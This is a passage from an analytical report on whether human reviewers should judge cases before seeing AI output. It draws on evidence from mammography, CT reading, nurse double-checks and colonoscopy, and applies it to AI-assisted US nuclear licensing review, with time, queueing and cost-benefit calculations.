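A fall of two percentage points would matter in a busy hospital, and blinding the specialists was a sensible precaution. But these preliminary figures come from the company that hopes to sell the product, so they deserve less weight than a randomised trial such as MASAI. We also can't tell much from an average about what radiologists do with a wrong draft. If the draft is wrong in 3% of cases and radiologists sign nearly all of those drafts unchanged, the human check has almost stopped working, but the overall discrepancy rate could still be lower than without AI.

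Drafted reports are probably the closest medical equivalent to an AI-written nuclear safety evaluation. The reviewer starts with finished prose and must notice what it leaves out.

### How often medication checks are independent

Hospitals provide evidence of what happens when thousands of busy people have to follow a rule of independence. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse works from the prescription and calculates the dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse reveals the answer. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) quotes a medication safety officer who described the difference as asking "can you check this morphine?" instead of "what is this?"

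Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital in Sydney. Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of the doses. Westbrook later reported in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (2026) that only 1% of these doses got one, while about 93% got a check in which the nurses shared information. An audit that only counted double checks would have found that the nurses nearly always complied.

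That hospital's policy described the steps in detail and included a flow chart, so vague rules were not to blame. Policies elsewhere are often less detailed. Halligan and colleagues examined those of 82 English hospital trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals. All of the trusts required double checks for at least some drugs, and 63% required the checks to be independent, but only 26% explained how to do an independent check or why independence matters. Of the 48 medication safety officers who replied to the team's survey, only 4% thought that staff always followed the policy.

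Nurses have understandable reasons for not checking independently. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of an available second nurse and a belief that the check was unnecessary all hindered double-checking. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes nurses on children's wards doing primed checks mainly to obtain the two required signatures. One nurse saw no point in repeating the whole process for a familiar dose, since "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

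A nuclear reviewer could feel the same about the fourth revision of a safety analysis that the AI has found acceptable three times. Blinding is somewhat easier for reviewers than for nurses, because reviewers work at a desk and software can hide the AI's answer from them. A nurse has to ask a colleague for help aloud and make a deliberate effort not to name the drug. But software can't make a reviewer think, and someone who expects the AI to be right could glance at the file and enter "conforms, 80% confident" just to see its answer.

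A regulator could check whether reviewers still make a real initial assessment by comparing the time they spend on it, the pages they cite and the share of seeded errors they catch before seeing the automated output. If they catch seeded errors only after seeing a correct output, the initial assessment has become a formality.

### Whether independence catches more errors

Where the policy required a double check, the Sydney nurses made about as many errors with one (72 per 100 doses) as without one (71 per 100). These figures include any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, and many were minor. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the data were compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase.

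That result is evidence against primed checks but provides almost none about independent checks, because the researchers saw only 43 of these among all 5,140 doses. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) found the same gap in the wider literature. Only three of the 13 studies it reviewed reported whether and how they distinguished independent from primed checks. The review found too little evidence to say that double checks reduce errors or harm.

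Double checks seemed to help when the policy let nurses decide whether to make them. There were 29 errors per 100 doses with a second check and 37 without. Nurses may have asked for a check when something seemed wrong, and paid more attention to the answer. The difference could also come from the kinds of drugs or nurses involved, although the researchers adjusted for several of these factors.

Simulations can test independent checking directly because researchers can ensure that the checks are independent. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) found that double checks caught more errors than single checks but still missed many. Seven of 21 pairs of nurses who double-checked noticed a planted dosing error, compared with two of 22 pairs who used a single check.

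Westbrook's team ran a larger trial with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In each two-hour session, two nurses prepared drugs with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes doing an independent double check. Across 640 chances to catch an error, nurses caught 66.3% with single checks and 77.7% with independent double checks.

If each nurse missed 33.7% of errors and their misses were unrelated, both would miss about 11% of errors. Together they missed 22.3%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 in the formula for overlapping misses given earlier. The rule of independence therefore provided only about half the benefit of full independence.

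Some errors were probably hard for everyone to catch, which would make the nurses miss the same ones. Westbrook also blames social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when sharing a task. Less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they went first in a double check. Overall, they caught 73.0% of errors alone and 67.0% with an independent double check, a difference that could be due to chance. Nurses with at least five years' experience improved from 63.2% alone to 82.5% with a double check.

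Blind-first review could have the same problem. A reviewer who knows the AI has already checked a file, and that its findings will appear in an hour, has less reason to search hard. Some mammography readers may have relaxed like this with the early detection software. Hiding the output stops reviewers from copying it, but they can still rely on the AI to catch what they miss. Seeded errors that the AI appears to miss would give reviewers a reason to keep looking, provided they learned afterwards which ones they had overlooked.

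Westbrook concludes that hospitals should stop requiring routine double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. The article cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped mandatory checks for high-risk drugs and saw no rise in errors, length of stay or deaths over 40 months and 4,417 patients. If most of the abandoned checks were primed, dropping them would have removed little protection. The case for letting people choose is also weaker in nuclear review, because a reviewer who trusts a wrong output has no reason to ask for a second opinion.

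Halligan and colleagues mention a review of double-checking in the chemical industry and aviation that also found no improvement in error detection when two people took part. Those industries are closer to nuclear power than a hospital ward is, but the tasks were checks of known steps, whereas a safety reviewer often has to decide what needs checking.

### Whether unaided practice preserves skill

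One argument for blind-first review is that it keeps reviewers in practice. If they always start from the automated output, they may lose the ability to find a flaw without it, and then the human check would fail when the AI did. Routine use of AI in colonoscopy gives some reason to worry about this.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

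The researchers suggest that regular use of AI had made the doctors less attentive or less skilled when working without it. A before-and-after comparison can't prove this. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer growths anyway. The patients may also have differed between the two periods. Three months is a short time for a skill built over thousands of examinations to decay, so a change in attention or habit is more plausible than a lasting loss of skill.

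The doctors' detection fell even though they still performed 47% of colonoscopies without AI in the second period. If AI was the cause, doing about half their cases unaided was not enough to prevent the decline. A regulator therefore shouldn't assume that a few blind reviews a month will maintain its reviewers' skills.

In blind-first review, unlike with alternating cases, the same person judges a case unaided and then learns what the system found. The reviewer could learn from the comparison or become careless on the first look. Cooper and colleagues suggest a training effect from independent reading as one possible reason why first readers recalled fewer women where second readers were blind, but differences between centres could explain this equally well. None of these studies followed blind-first reviewers long enough to see whether they kept their skills. To find out, a regulator could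 give all its reviewers a few cases each year with no automated output at any stage and track how many planted flaws they find.

### What observation cannot separate

In routine use, the people who work under a procedure have often helped choose it. German radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, English screening centres chose whether to use blinding, and nurses chose when to ask for optional checks. Statistical adjustment can account for age, experience and other recorded differences, but not for how careful a centre is in general or a nurse's suspicion that something is wrong.

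When an organisation introduces AI, staff also receive training, managers watch the results more closely, and the software may direct attention to harder cases. Any of these changes, or the output itself, could raise detection even if the order of the judgments made no difference. None of the screening programmes compared groups that differed only in this order.

MASAI shows that researchers can randomise a procedure inside a working service. A nuclear regulator could similarly assign eligible findings at random to blind-first or AI-first review, with the same adjudication for both. The regulator would again need to seed errors to get enough wrong outputs.

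It would also need them because nuclear review lacks the feedback that screening has. A missed cancer usually becomes apparent within a few years, and researchers can then count it. A flaw in the analysis of an emergency cooling system may stay hidden for the life of the plant if no pipe breaks and the system is never needed. A low count of known errors could therefore mean that the reviewers are good or that nothing has tested their decisions yet.

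## What blind-first review costs in time and throughput

Blind-first review uses up specialists' time in three obvious ways: the unaided assessment, the comparison with the automated output after the reveal, and the adjudication of disagreements. A fourth cost is easier to overlook, because it is time the reviewer would have saved by letting the AI point to the right pages. Compared with AI-first review, the average extra time per finding is:

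extra time = (U − A) + C + d·J

Here U is the time the reviewer needs to assess the finding unaided, A is the time AI-first review would take, and C is the time to compare the two conclusions. d is the share of findings that go to adjudication, and J is the number of hours each adjudication takes. The first term, U − A, is the time AI-first review would have saved. For simplicity, the formula assumes that AI-first review leads to no adjudication.

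Suppose the battery reviewer needs four hours to check the calculation unaided and another half hour to compare the result with the automated output. A reviewer who saw the output first but still worked through the whole calculation might take three and a half hours, so blind-first review would add one hour, not counting any adjudication. If the AI-first reviewer instead spent half an hour checking only the pages the system cites, blind-first review would add four hours and take nine times as long.

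The gap is even wider when the AI replaces a long search. A person reading one page a minute needs 50 hours to confirm that nothing in a 3,000-page submission contradicts the assumed room temperature. A regulator could save most of that time by letting the AI find the relevant pages and hiding only its conclusion. But the choice of pages would again give hints about that conclusion, as described earlier, and this approach would do little to prevent omission errors.

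The expert experiments fit this pattern. Fogliato and colleagues found no measurable difference in reading times when participants judged first, and Everett and colleagues found an increase of only 9% to 15%. This is probably because participants had to work through the whole case in either order.

### Reading times for CT scans

Radiologists have timed both blind-first and AI-first review in chest CT, where they look for small growths called nodules, and in CT colonography, where they look for polyps in the bowel. In *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, Gleeson, Revel and colleagues (2023) call software a "concurrent reader" if radiologists can see its results while they read (AI-first review), and contrast it with the "second reader" familiar from mammography (blind-first review).

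In *Comparison of sensitivity and reading time for the use of computer-aided detection* (Beyer, Zierott and colleagues, 2007), four radiologists read 50 chest scans with and without detection software. When they saw the software's marks from the start, they saved 20 seconds per scan compared with using no software, but found no more of the nodules larger than 4 mm. When they saw the marks only after reading the scan themselves, they took 43 seconds longer than without the software, and detection rose from 68% to 75%.

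Other chest studies also found blind-first reading slower, but their results differ on whether it detects more nodules. Matsumoto, Ohno and colleagues (2013), in *Computer-aided detection of lung nodules on multidetector CT*, found no significant difference in detection. *Comparison of two reader modes of computer-aided diagnosis in lung nodules*, which tested a newer deep-learning system, also found no significant difference. In Faccioli, D'Onofrio and Pozzi Mucelli (2010), *Evaluation of a method of computer-aided detection (CAD) of pulmonary nodules*, blind-first readers found more nodules, but different radiologists did the AI-first readings, so differences between the radiologists may partly explain the gap.

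In *CT colonography*, Taylor, Charman and colleagues had ten radiologists read 25 colonography cases in both orders. AuntMinnie's *Concurrent CAD read yields greater VC efficiency, at a cost* gives the minutes per case. In *Computer-Aided Detection for Computed Tomographic Colonography Screening*, Iussich, Correale and colleagues studied 182 patients and came closest to the nine-step procedure, because their software locked the unaided reading before showing any marks.

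| Study | Minutes, no software | Minutes, AI-first | Minutes, blind-first | Detection, AI-first / blind-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues (chest) | 4.9 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 68% / 75% of nodules over 4 mm |
| Matsumoto and colleagues (chest) | Not reported | 2.2 | 3.5 | No significant difference |
| *Comparison of two reader modes* (chest) | 3.9 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 65% / 67% of nodules |
| Faccioli and colleagues (chest) | 2.3 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 5 points higher with blind-first |
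| Taylor and colleagues (bowel) | 11 | 12 | 15 | No significant difference |
| Iussich and colleagues (bowel) | 5.3 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 89% / 86% of patients with a large enough growth |

Blind-first reading took between 23% and 78% longer than AI-first reading, but not always for the same reason. With the deep-learning system, it took 129 seconds longer. About 70 of those seconds were time that AI-first reading saved compared with reading without software, and the other 59 were spent checking the marks. In both bowel studies and in Faccioli's, AI-first reading was slower than reading without software, so all the extra time came from checking the marks as a separate step.

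The time this step takes depends on how much the system flags. The software in Iussich's study put about a dozen marks on each of a patient's two scans, most of them false, and checking time rose by about 8.5 seconds for each additional mark. The German screening alert described earlier added much less time. According to Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations that could trigger an alert and 30 seconds on those the AI had left unclassified. Only about 1.5% of examinations could trigger an alert, so the difference adds about one second to the average reading. In nuclear review, checking the system's output after a blind assessment would take much longer if it listed 50 minor doubts per file than if it reported only serious disagreements.

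### Whether the extra minutes buy better detection

Blind-first readers may find more partly because they look for longer. A fairer comparison would give AI-first readers extra time too, and Iussich's study nearly did. Its AI-first readers checked the software's marks, then spent just under two minutes searching the rest of the bowel. They were still about two minutes faster than the blind-first readers and detected at least as many of the patients with growths. During the extra search, they also found two cancers that the software had not marked. The software's maker partly funded the study and employed two of its authors, so an independent repeat would be welcome.

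A regulator could test a similar procedure, in which reviewers see the output first and must then search the parts of the file that the system did not cite. This would take less time than a full blind assessment and might catch some omission errors. It would not prevent anchoring, and a quick look through 300 pages of argument would probably reveal less than a quick look through a scan.

Besides searching hurriedly, AI-first readers may also dismiss correct marks. Some radiologists in Taylor's study found polyps unaided but missed them when the software's marks were visible, even though the software had correctly marked 68% of these polyps. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the radiologists had learned to dismiss true marks after seeing so many false ones.

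Reviews of more studies generally find that blind-first reading is slower, but they differ on how much. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment* reports that AI-first reading of lung scans was 11% to 30% faster than unaided reading, and blind-first reading was 11% to 26% slower. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a newer meta-analysis, reports that AI-first reading was 11 seconds faster on average and blind-first reading 78 seconds slower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

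Time savings measured in an experiment may also shrink in daily work. *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging* pooled four studies of CT reading and found no clear difference in reading time with AI. If AI-first review saves little time in practice, there is little saving to lose by reviewing blind first.

Blind-first review gives up a much larger saving when AI would otherwise remove cases from the pile altogether. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of human and artificial intelligence collaboration on workload reduction*, found that seeing AI output while reading cut reading time by 27%, whereas having AI screen the cases first cut the number of readings by 62%. An AI that reads thousands of pages so that a reviewer doesn't have to is closer to screening, so the percentages from CT scans likely understate how much blind-first review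 would slow that kind of nuclear work.

### What adjudication adds

Arbitration can use up some of the time that AI saves. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second of two human readers with AI, using old mammograms from 50,000 women at two English centres. Pairs of readers then settled the cases that needed arbitration.

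At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, the AI removed 23,019 human readings but raised the number of arbitrations from 891 to 2,158. If an arbitration takes as much time as five ordinary readings, as Warren and colleagues assume, the extra arbitrations use up about 28% of the time saved. The other centre already arbitrated every recall, so the AI added fewer arbitrations there, using up about 13% of the time saved. A regulator that adds AI to the work of a single reviewer has no second reading to save, so all its adjudication time is additional.

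That time does not always lead to a better decision. Of the cancers that came to light between screenings, the first reader or the AI had flagged 32% before arbitration, but only 9% still led to a recall after it. The arbitrators sometimes had good reason to be sceptical, since the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cancer cases where they overruled it.

The number of disputes also depends on how readily the system flags cases. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* lists a study in which arbitrations rose by 305% at one setting and 113% at a stricter one. A regulator could also use a stricter setting to reduce its adjudication work, but the system would then miss more problems.

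### A capacity calculation

Suppose a regulator has 400 findings to review, and AI-first review takes half an hour for each, or 200 hours in total. If 10% of the findings also get a four-hour blind assessment, that adds 160 hours and brings the total to 360. If all of them do, the total is 1,800 hours. A specialist with 30 hours a week for this work would need just under seven weeks, 12 weeks and 60 weeks, respectively. Findings assessed blind still need the half hour because the reviewer has to examine the AI output afterward.

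Disagreements add to these totals. Suppose each one takes six hours: four for a second blind assessment and two to compare the reasons and write up the decision. The simulated confirmation trees needed a tiebreak in roughly 20% to 50% of cases, so the table uses disagreement rates of 20% and 40%.

| Findings with a blind assessment | Hours before adjudication | Total if 20% are disputed | Total if 40% are disputed |
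|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 40 (10%) | 360 | 408 | 456 |
| 400 (all) | 1,800 | 2,280 | 2,760 |

At the 20% rate, each blind assessment takes an average of 5.2 extra hours, with four for the assessment and 1.2 for its share of the adjudication. A team with 300 hours has 100 left after the AI-first work, enough for about 19 blind assessments. In the battery example, the reviewers would have examined the whole case anyway, so blind-first review added one hour. In cases like that, the average extra time falls to 2.2 hours, including adjudication, and the same 100 hours cover about 45 assessments.

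These figures are invented, and the four hours matter most. A regulator could replace the figures with its own by timing the review of a few dozen findings in each order. It should time the blind assessment, the comparison and the adjudication separately, because a delay in each needs a different remedy.

### Scarce specialists, queues and shortcuts

Staff time is not interchangeable. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* notes that some British services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate. AI may therefore save one group's time but take up more of a scarcer group's. Warren and colleagues report that the UK already has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs. A nuclear regulator with two battery specialists would have the same problem, because every disputed battery finding would occupy both.

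Delays can grow much faster than workloads. In the simplest queueing model, where cases arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait before work starts is:

wait = length of an average case × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the share of time the specialist is busy. If a specialist is busy 70% of the time and spends an average of five hours on a case, each new case waits about 12 working hours. If blind-first review adds one hour per case, the specialist is busy 84% of the time and the wait rises to about 32 hours. So 20% more work per case nearly triples the wait, which could matter a great deal to a regulator with a licensing deadline.

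However, assessing findings is only part of a specialist's job. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* concluded that halving screen reading at Norwegian breast centres would have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, because they also examine women with symptoms. Nuclear reviewers also spend time on meetings and questions to the applicant, so a large percentage increase in assessment time may add only modestly to the total time spent on a project.

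Reviewers may also resent the extra step. Gleeson and colleagues write that second-reader software has a reputation as a "time-thief", because experienced radiologists already find most nodules and then have to sort through the software's false marks. When Fogliato and colleagues asked radiologists whether they would use the tool in their daily work, the blind-first group averaged 3.2 out of 7 and the AI-first group 4.2, though this difference could be due to chance.

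People who resent a step or are short of time may skip it. In the Everett trial, six doctors departed from the instructions even though the researchers collected full transcripts, and all six were in the blind-first group. Gleeson and colleagues worry that young radiologists on call will base their reports on AI results, a use the software isn't licensed for.

Timing studies seldom capture how heavy workloads affect blind review, because their participants have protected time and no backlog. A regulator that requires 400 blind assessments but has the staff for 40 is likely to get 400 hasty entries, made mainly to unlock the automated output. These would still add delay and record-keeping but provide little independent judgment, so the regulator should require only as many blind assessments as its specialists have time to do properly.

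## Choosing which findings get a blind-first review: the nuclear case

Most regulators will have time for only a few blind assessments, so they will have to choose which findings get one. The US nuclear regulator may face this choice soon, because AI is already used in both writing and reviewing licence applications.

### How AI is used in US nuclear licensing

A 2025 executive order gave the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tighter deadlines of 18 months for new reactors and 12 months for licence renewals, according to the NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies*. Applications can be very large. The NRC's review of the NuScale small reactor involved more than 250,000 staff hours and about two million pages, according to *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2025).

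Since August 2025, NRC staff have had their own AI assistant, SimplifAI, which runs on an OpenAI model and uses NRC documents to answer questions. FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) reports that using it is optional and that most of the agency's AI projects are still pilots. Staff also use Microsoft's Copilot to look up precedents and compare documents, and the agency is testing AI on an application for an enrichment plant.

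Nakanishi's *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* gives a more detailed example. A power uprate is a request to run an existing reactor at higher power. The NRC divides the review into about 120 technical areas and wants to finish it in less than 12 months. Staff are testing prompts that have the AI compare an application with earlier ones and check it against questions the NRC has asked before. Another prompt has the AI sort the technical sections into three bins for a graded review, in which some sections get more scrutiny than others.

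The nuclear industry is using AI too. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes a tool for operating plants, and the Department of Energy has tested AI that writes licence applications. In one demonstration, a tool from the company Everstar turned preliminary safety documents into a 208-page chapter in about a day. The department estimates that a team would have needed four to six weeks, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). But the tool sometimes confused a safety limit with a normal operating range. The department plans to have AI write drafts and experts refine and review them, which would make AI-first review the norm.

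In a case study with the same title as the earlier Idaho paper, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) had AI draft a chapter about a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. Safety analysts estimated that the draft would halve the writing time. They also found that it described emergency core cooling and boric acid systems that the reactor doesn't have, and gave a power of 600 megawatts for a test facility limited to 20. The tool used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Newer models should make fewer such errors, but the remaining errors will probably be harder to spot.

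Nobody has yet measured the time saved over a complete review. The analysts' 50% is a guess based on reading one chapter. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) projects a 65% cut in review time and up to 77% less labour. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports a similar claim by Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer. The NRC reviewed TerraPower's first Kemmerer reactor in 18 months instead of the planned 27, but it has also changed many other procedures, so it is unclear how much AI contributed.

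Another risk arises when the applicant and the regulator both use AI, because similar models may make similar mistakes. SimplifAI and the Idaho drafting tool both relied on OpenAI models. If the applicant's AI left out the fact that batteries lose capacity in the cold, the regulator's AI might not catch the omission. The human reviewer would then be the first independent check.

### What Stein proposes

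Stein would require blind-first review only where an undetected AI error would do enough harm to justify the cost. The main candidates are conclusions that directly affect whether a safety case is acceptable. Stein writes that the requirement "should not be universal" for AI-assisted work.

Four other controls would accompany blind-first review. The nine-step procedure already includes two of them: the output shows its assumptions and limits, and each finding links to its sources. Third, staff would regularly do some reviews without AI to keep up their skills. Fourth, a named person would be responsible for each finding they approve, and managers would track how deeply reviewers check the output, how often they accept it, and how many seeded errors they catch.

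The emphasis on a named person comes from a later experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which people who felt personally accountable for their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Merely following a procedure did not protect against these errors as well. Stein also wants managers to protect reviewers who disagree with the AI, because a formal right to object is of little use to someone who will be blamed for the delay.

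Stein acknowledges that direct evidence from nuclear review is limited and describes the paper's contribution as "anticipatory". Stein uses an example from the Iraq war to show how an organisation can let human checks decay. In 2003, crews operating Patriot missiles shot down a British and an American aircraft that their system had wrongly classified as threats, killing three people. A later analysis attributed the shootdowns to training and culture that put too little emphasis on verifying the system's classifications. The example is a good reason to worry about habits at a regulator, but it is much weaker evidence for blind-first review in particular, because missile crews have seconds to decide and nuclear reviewers have months.

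No nuclear regulator appears to require blind-first review. The Canadian, British and American regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) come closest in their joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They call for robust verification where an unnoticed AI error could significantly affect safety, and warn that people who trust a system completely may stop being an effective backup. But they say these points are neither requirements nor guidance.

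The NRC's own documents are no more specific about the order of review. The NRC's *How We Are Using AI* describes AI as a support tool and not a substitute for professional judgment. Flanders's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* lists the agency's AI governance policies as still in development. According to Stein, existing guidance on human factors mainly covers automation at the plants the NRC regulates and does not cover how the NRC conducts its own reviews. A reviewer could read the AI's conclusion first, then sign it, and still comply with all of this.

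### When a blind assessment is worth its cost

A regulator can turn Stein's condition into a rule by comparing expected losses. Let q be the chance that the automated output on a finding is wrong, and L the average loss if the reviewer doesn't catch the error. AI-first reviewers catch a share d_a of wrong outputs, and blind-first reviewers catch a share d_b. The expected loss per finding is q(1 − d_a)L with AI-first review and q(1 − d_b)L with blind-first review. Blind-first review is worthwhile when it reduces the expected loss by more than its extra cost, C:

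q(d_b − d_a)L > C

Suppose the output is wrong 2% of the time, blind-first review raises the chance of catching an error by 15 percentage points, and the extra work costs $600 per assessment, or just under two hours at the NRC's full rate of $318 an hour. On average, 1,000 blind assessments would catch three errors that AI-first reviewers would have missed, at a cost of $600,000. The regulator should pay for them if each missed error would cost more than $200,000.

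A gain of 15 points is optimistic. The thought-forcing designs had roughly that effect on laypeople choosing ingredients in photographs of meals. In the expert experiments, the gain was about four points for the veterinary radiologists and about two for Pesapane's breast radiologists, and either could be due to chance. The table shows how large the loss has to be with each of these gains.

| Gain in detection | Loss needed if 2% of outputs are wrong | Loss needed if 0.5% are wrong |
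|---|---|---|
| 15 points | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| 4 points | $750,000 | $3 million |
| 2 points | $1.5 million | $6 million |

If each blind assessment took 5.2 extra hours, as in the earlier capacity calculation, it would cost about $1,650 and all these thresholds would nearly triple. If blind-first review does not improve detection, no loss is large enough to justify it.

L is much smaller than the cost of a nuclear accident, because most errors in a review never lead to one. Suppose later checks catch half of the errors that get past the reviewer, and each of the rest has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident that costs $10 billion. The average loss per error that gets past the reviewer is then $500,000. If 2% of outputs were wrong, this loss would justify a blind assessment for a gain of 15 points, but not for a gain of four. A wrong page reference, by contrast, might take an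 hour to correct.

Nobody can estimate these quantities precisely, so the rule is more useful for ranking topics than for settling borderline cases. A regulator could estimate the benefit per hour of specialist time for each topic, then work down the list until the hours run out.

The rule so far leaves out the harm that reviewers do by rejecting output that is right. Let r_a and r_b be the shares of right outputs that AI-first and blind-first reviewers reject, and K the average cost of a wrong rejection. The condition becomes:

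q(d_b − d_a)L > C + (1 − q)(r_b − r_a)K

Suppose blind-first review raises the share of correct outputs that reviewers reject by two percentage points, and each of these extra rejections costs $10,000 in needless questions and delay. This adds 0.98 × 0.02 × $10,000, or $196, to the cost of each assessment. The loss needed to justify blind-first review then rises from $200,000 to about $265,000.

But some of the system's correct outputs are warnings, and rejecting one can be as bad as missing a flaw. Suppose the system correctly reports a serious flaw in 80 of 1,000 findings and misses one in another 20. Blind-first review with a gain of 15 percentage points would catch three more of the missed flaws. If it also led reviewers to dismiss an extra 2% of the correct warnings, 1.6 other flaws would get through. The net gain would fall to 1.4 flaws, and the loss from a missed flaw would have to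 be about $430,000, higher than before, to justify spending $600 per finding. A regulator could prevent most of this harm by requiring a second person to agree before anyone dismisses a warning from the AI.

### Hazards that the system never mentions

Stein's proposal applies to conclusions the AI has generated. If the AI overlooks a hazard, there may be no conclusion about it to select for blind-first review.

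*From Data to Evidence* (Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear) describes a drafting tool that shows how this could happen despite careful safeguards. The tool flags topics for which it has found too little evidence and sentences that it can't match to a source. However, it measures evidence by how closely a passage resembles the topic, so a passage about battery ageing might count as enough evidence on battery capacity even if nothing in the file mentions the cold. Users can also mark a system as not applicable to the reactor, and the tool then writes a brief statement and skips the section. If the user was mistaken, an important analysis would be missing and nothing would trigger a flag.

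A regulator can deal with much of this problem by choosing topics before the AI runs. For a power uprate, staff could pick the 12 of the 120 technical areas where a mistake could do the most harm. Reviewers would assess those 12 blind regardless of what the AI found. People should make this selection because if the AI sorts the sections, as in Nakanishi's example, it might underestimate the importance of a section in which it then misses a flaw.

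Choosing findings in advance also keeps the assignment from revealing the system's output. The system can still flag a finding after the initial assessment, as the German screening alert did.

The other 108 areas would still get no blind assessment, so a regulator could also check a random sample of outputs that report no issue. Suppose 2% of these outputs contain a flaw and a blind reviewer would find 70% of those flaws. A sample of 50 would have about a 50% chance of revealing at least one, and a sample of 200 would have a 94% chance. If reviewers find nothing in 150 outputs, the regulator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 2% contain a flaw its reviewers can find.

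This sample can also reveal the AI's conclusion, if reviewers know that every case from outside the 12 chosen areas comes from the "no issue" sample. The regulator can avoid this by drawing the sample from all 108 remaining areas before the AI runs. Most of the sampled areas will have no flagged issue, but the reviewer won't know which.

Reviewing six random areas as well as the 12 chosen ones would mean 18 blind assessments per uprate application. At 5.2 hours each, they would take about 94 hours, just within the 100 spare hours in the earlier capacity calculation. But with six random areas per application, the regulator would need at least 25 applications to reach a sample of 150, so it should probably combine results from different kinds of review.

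### Whether the most critical findings benefit most

In the veterinary X-ray experiment, the order of review made little difference to how often radiologists accepted flags on critical findings. This is a problem for any rule that chooses findings for blind-first review by seriousness alone. If experts already check critical findings carefully, blind-first review could improve detection least on the findings with the largest potential losses.

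Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong, and an error about emergency cooling would cost $1 million on average. If blind-first review raises detection by only two percentage points, because everyone is already careful about emergency cooling, a blind assessment would be worth $400. An error about room ventilation might cost only $400,000, but if reviewers tend to approve such findings with little scrutiny, blind-first review might raise detection by ten points. A blind assessment would then be worth $800, so the less serious topic would be the better choice.

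The X-ray result is too uncertain to justify leaving critical topics out of blind-first review, and it concerned flags that radiologists accepted, not problems the system failed to flag. It would be sensible to start with the topics where an error would do the most harm, measure the gain in detection there, and move some of the blind assessments elsewhere if the gain is small.

### Selecting by the system's confidence

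Another approach is to let the AI decide the cases it is confident about and send the rest to people. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested this in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, with members of the public as fact-checkers. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements were true while seeing GPT-4o's estimate of the probability. When that estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people would have been right more often if they had followed the AI. In between, they did better than the AI. For example, they were right 62% of the time when its estimate was 50%.

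The researchers then compared several arrangements with new participants. The table gives the share of statements classified correctly.

| Arrangement | People saw the AI's estimate | People did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| AI decided the confident cases, people the rest | 74.9% | 74.7% |
| People decided every case | 72.3% | 68.9% |

Once the AI had handled the cases it was confident about, hiding its estimates from people made almost no difference. This is mildly encouraging for blind-first review, because it suggests that reviewers lose little by not seeing output that is close to a guess. But the researchers did not test blind-first review itself. People in the right-hand column never saw the AI's estimate for each statement, even after they had answered, and the researchers deliberately left out designs that collect a person's judgment first and then combine it with the AI's.

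Their policy also makes sense only if all errors are equally bad, as they were in this experiment. Suppose a nuclear review system gives 900 of its 1,000 findings a high confidence rating and the other 100 a low one, and that 1% of the high-confidence findings and 20% of the low-confidence findings are wrong. If people review only the low-confidence findings, nobody will catch the nine high-confidence errors, any of which could involve the emergency cooling system.

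Confidence is still useful as evidence about q. In this example, with a gain of 15 points and a cost of $600, a blind assessment pays off if an error would cost more than $20,000 for an uncertain finding or $400,000 for a confident one. But the gain is unlikely to be the same for both. In the fact-checking experiment, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its estimate was 50%. A reviewer who sees "uncertain" will probably look carefully anyway, so hiding the output may help more when the system is confident.

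Selecting findings by confidence also gives reviewers information about the output. About 65% of the statements in the experiment were true, but only 57% of those the AI passed to people who couldn't see its estimates were true. The researchers told participants the 57% figure and designed the policy to account for its effect on their answers. Nuclear reviewers who received only uncertain findings would soon work out something similar for themselves.

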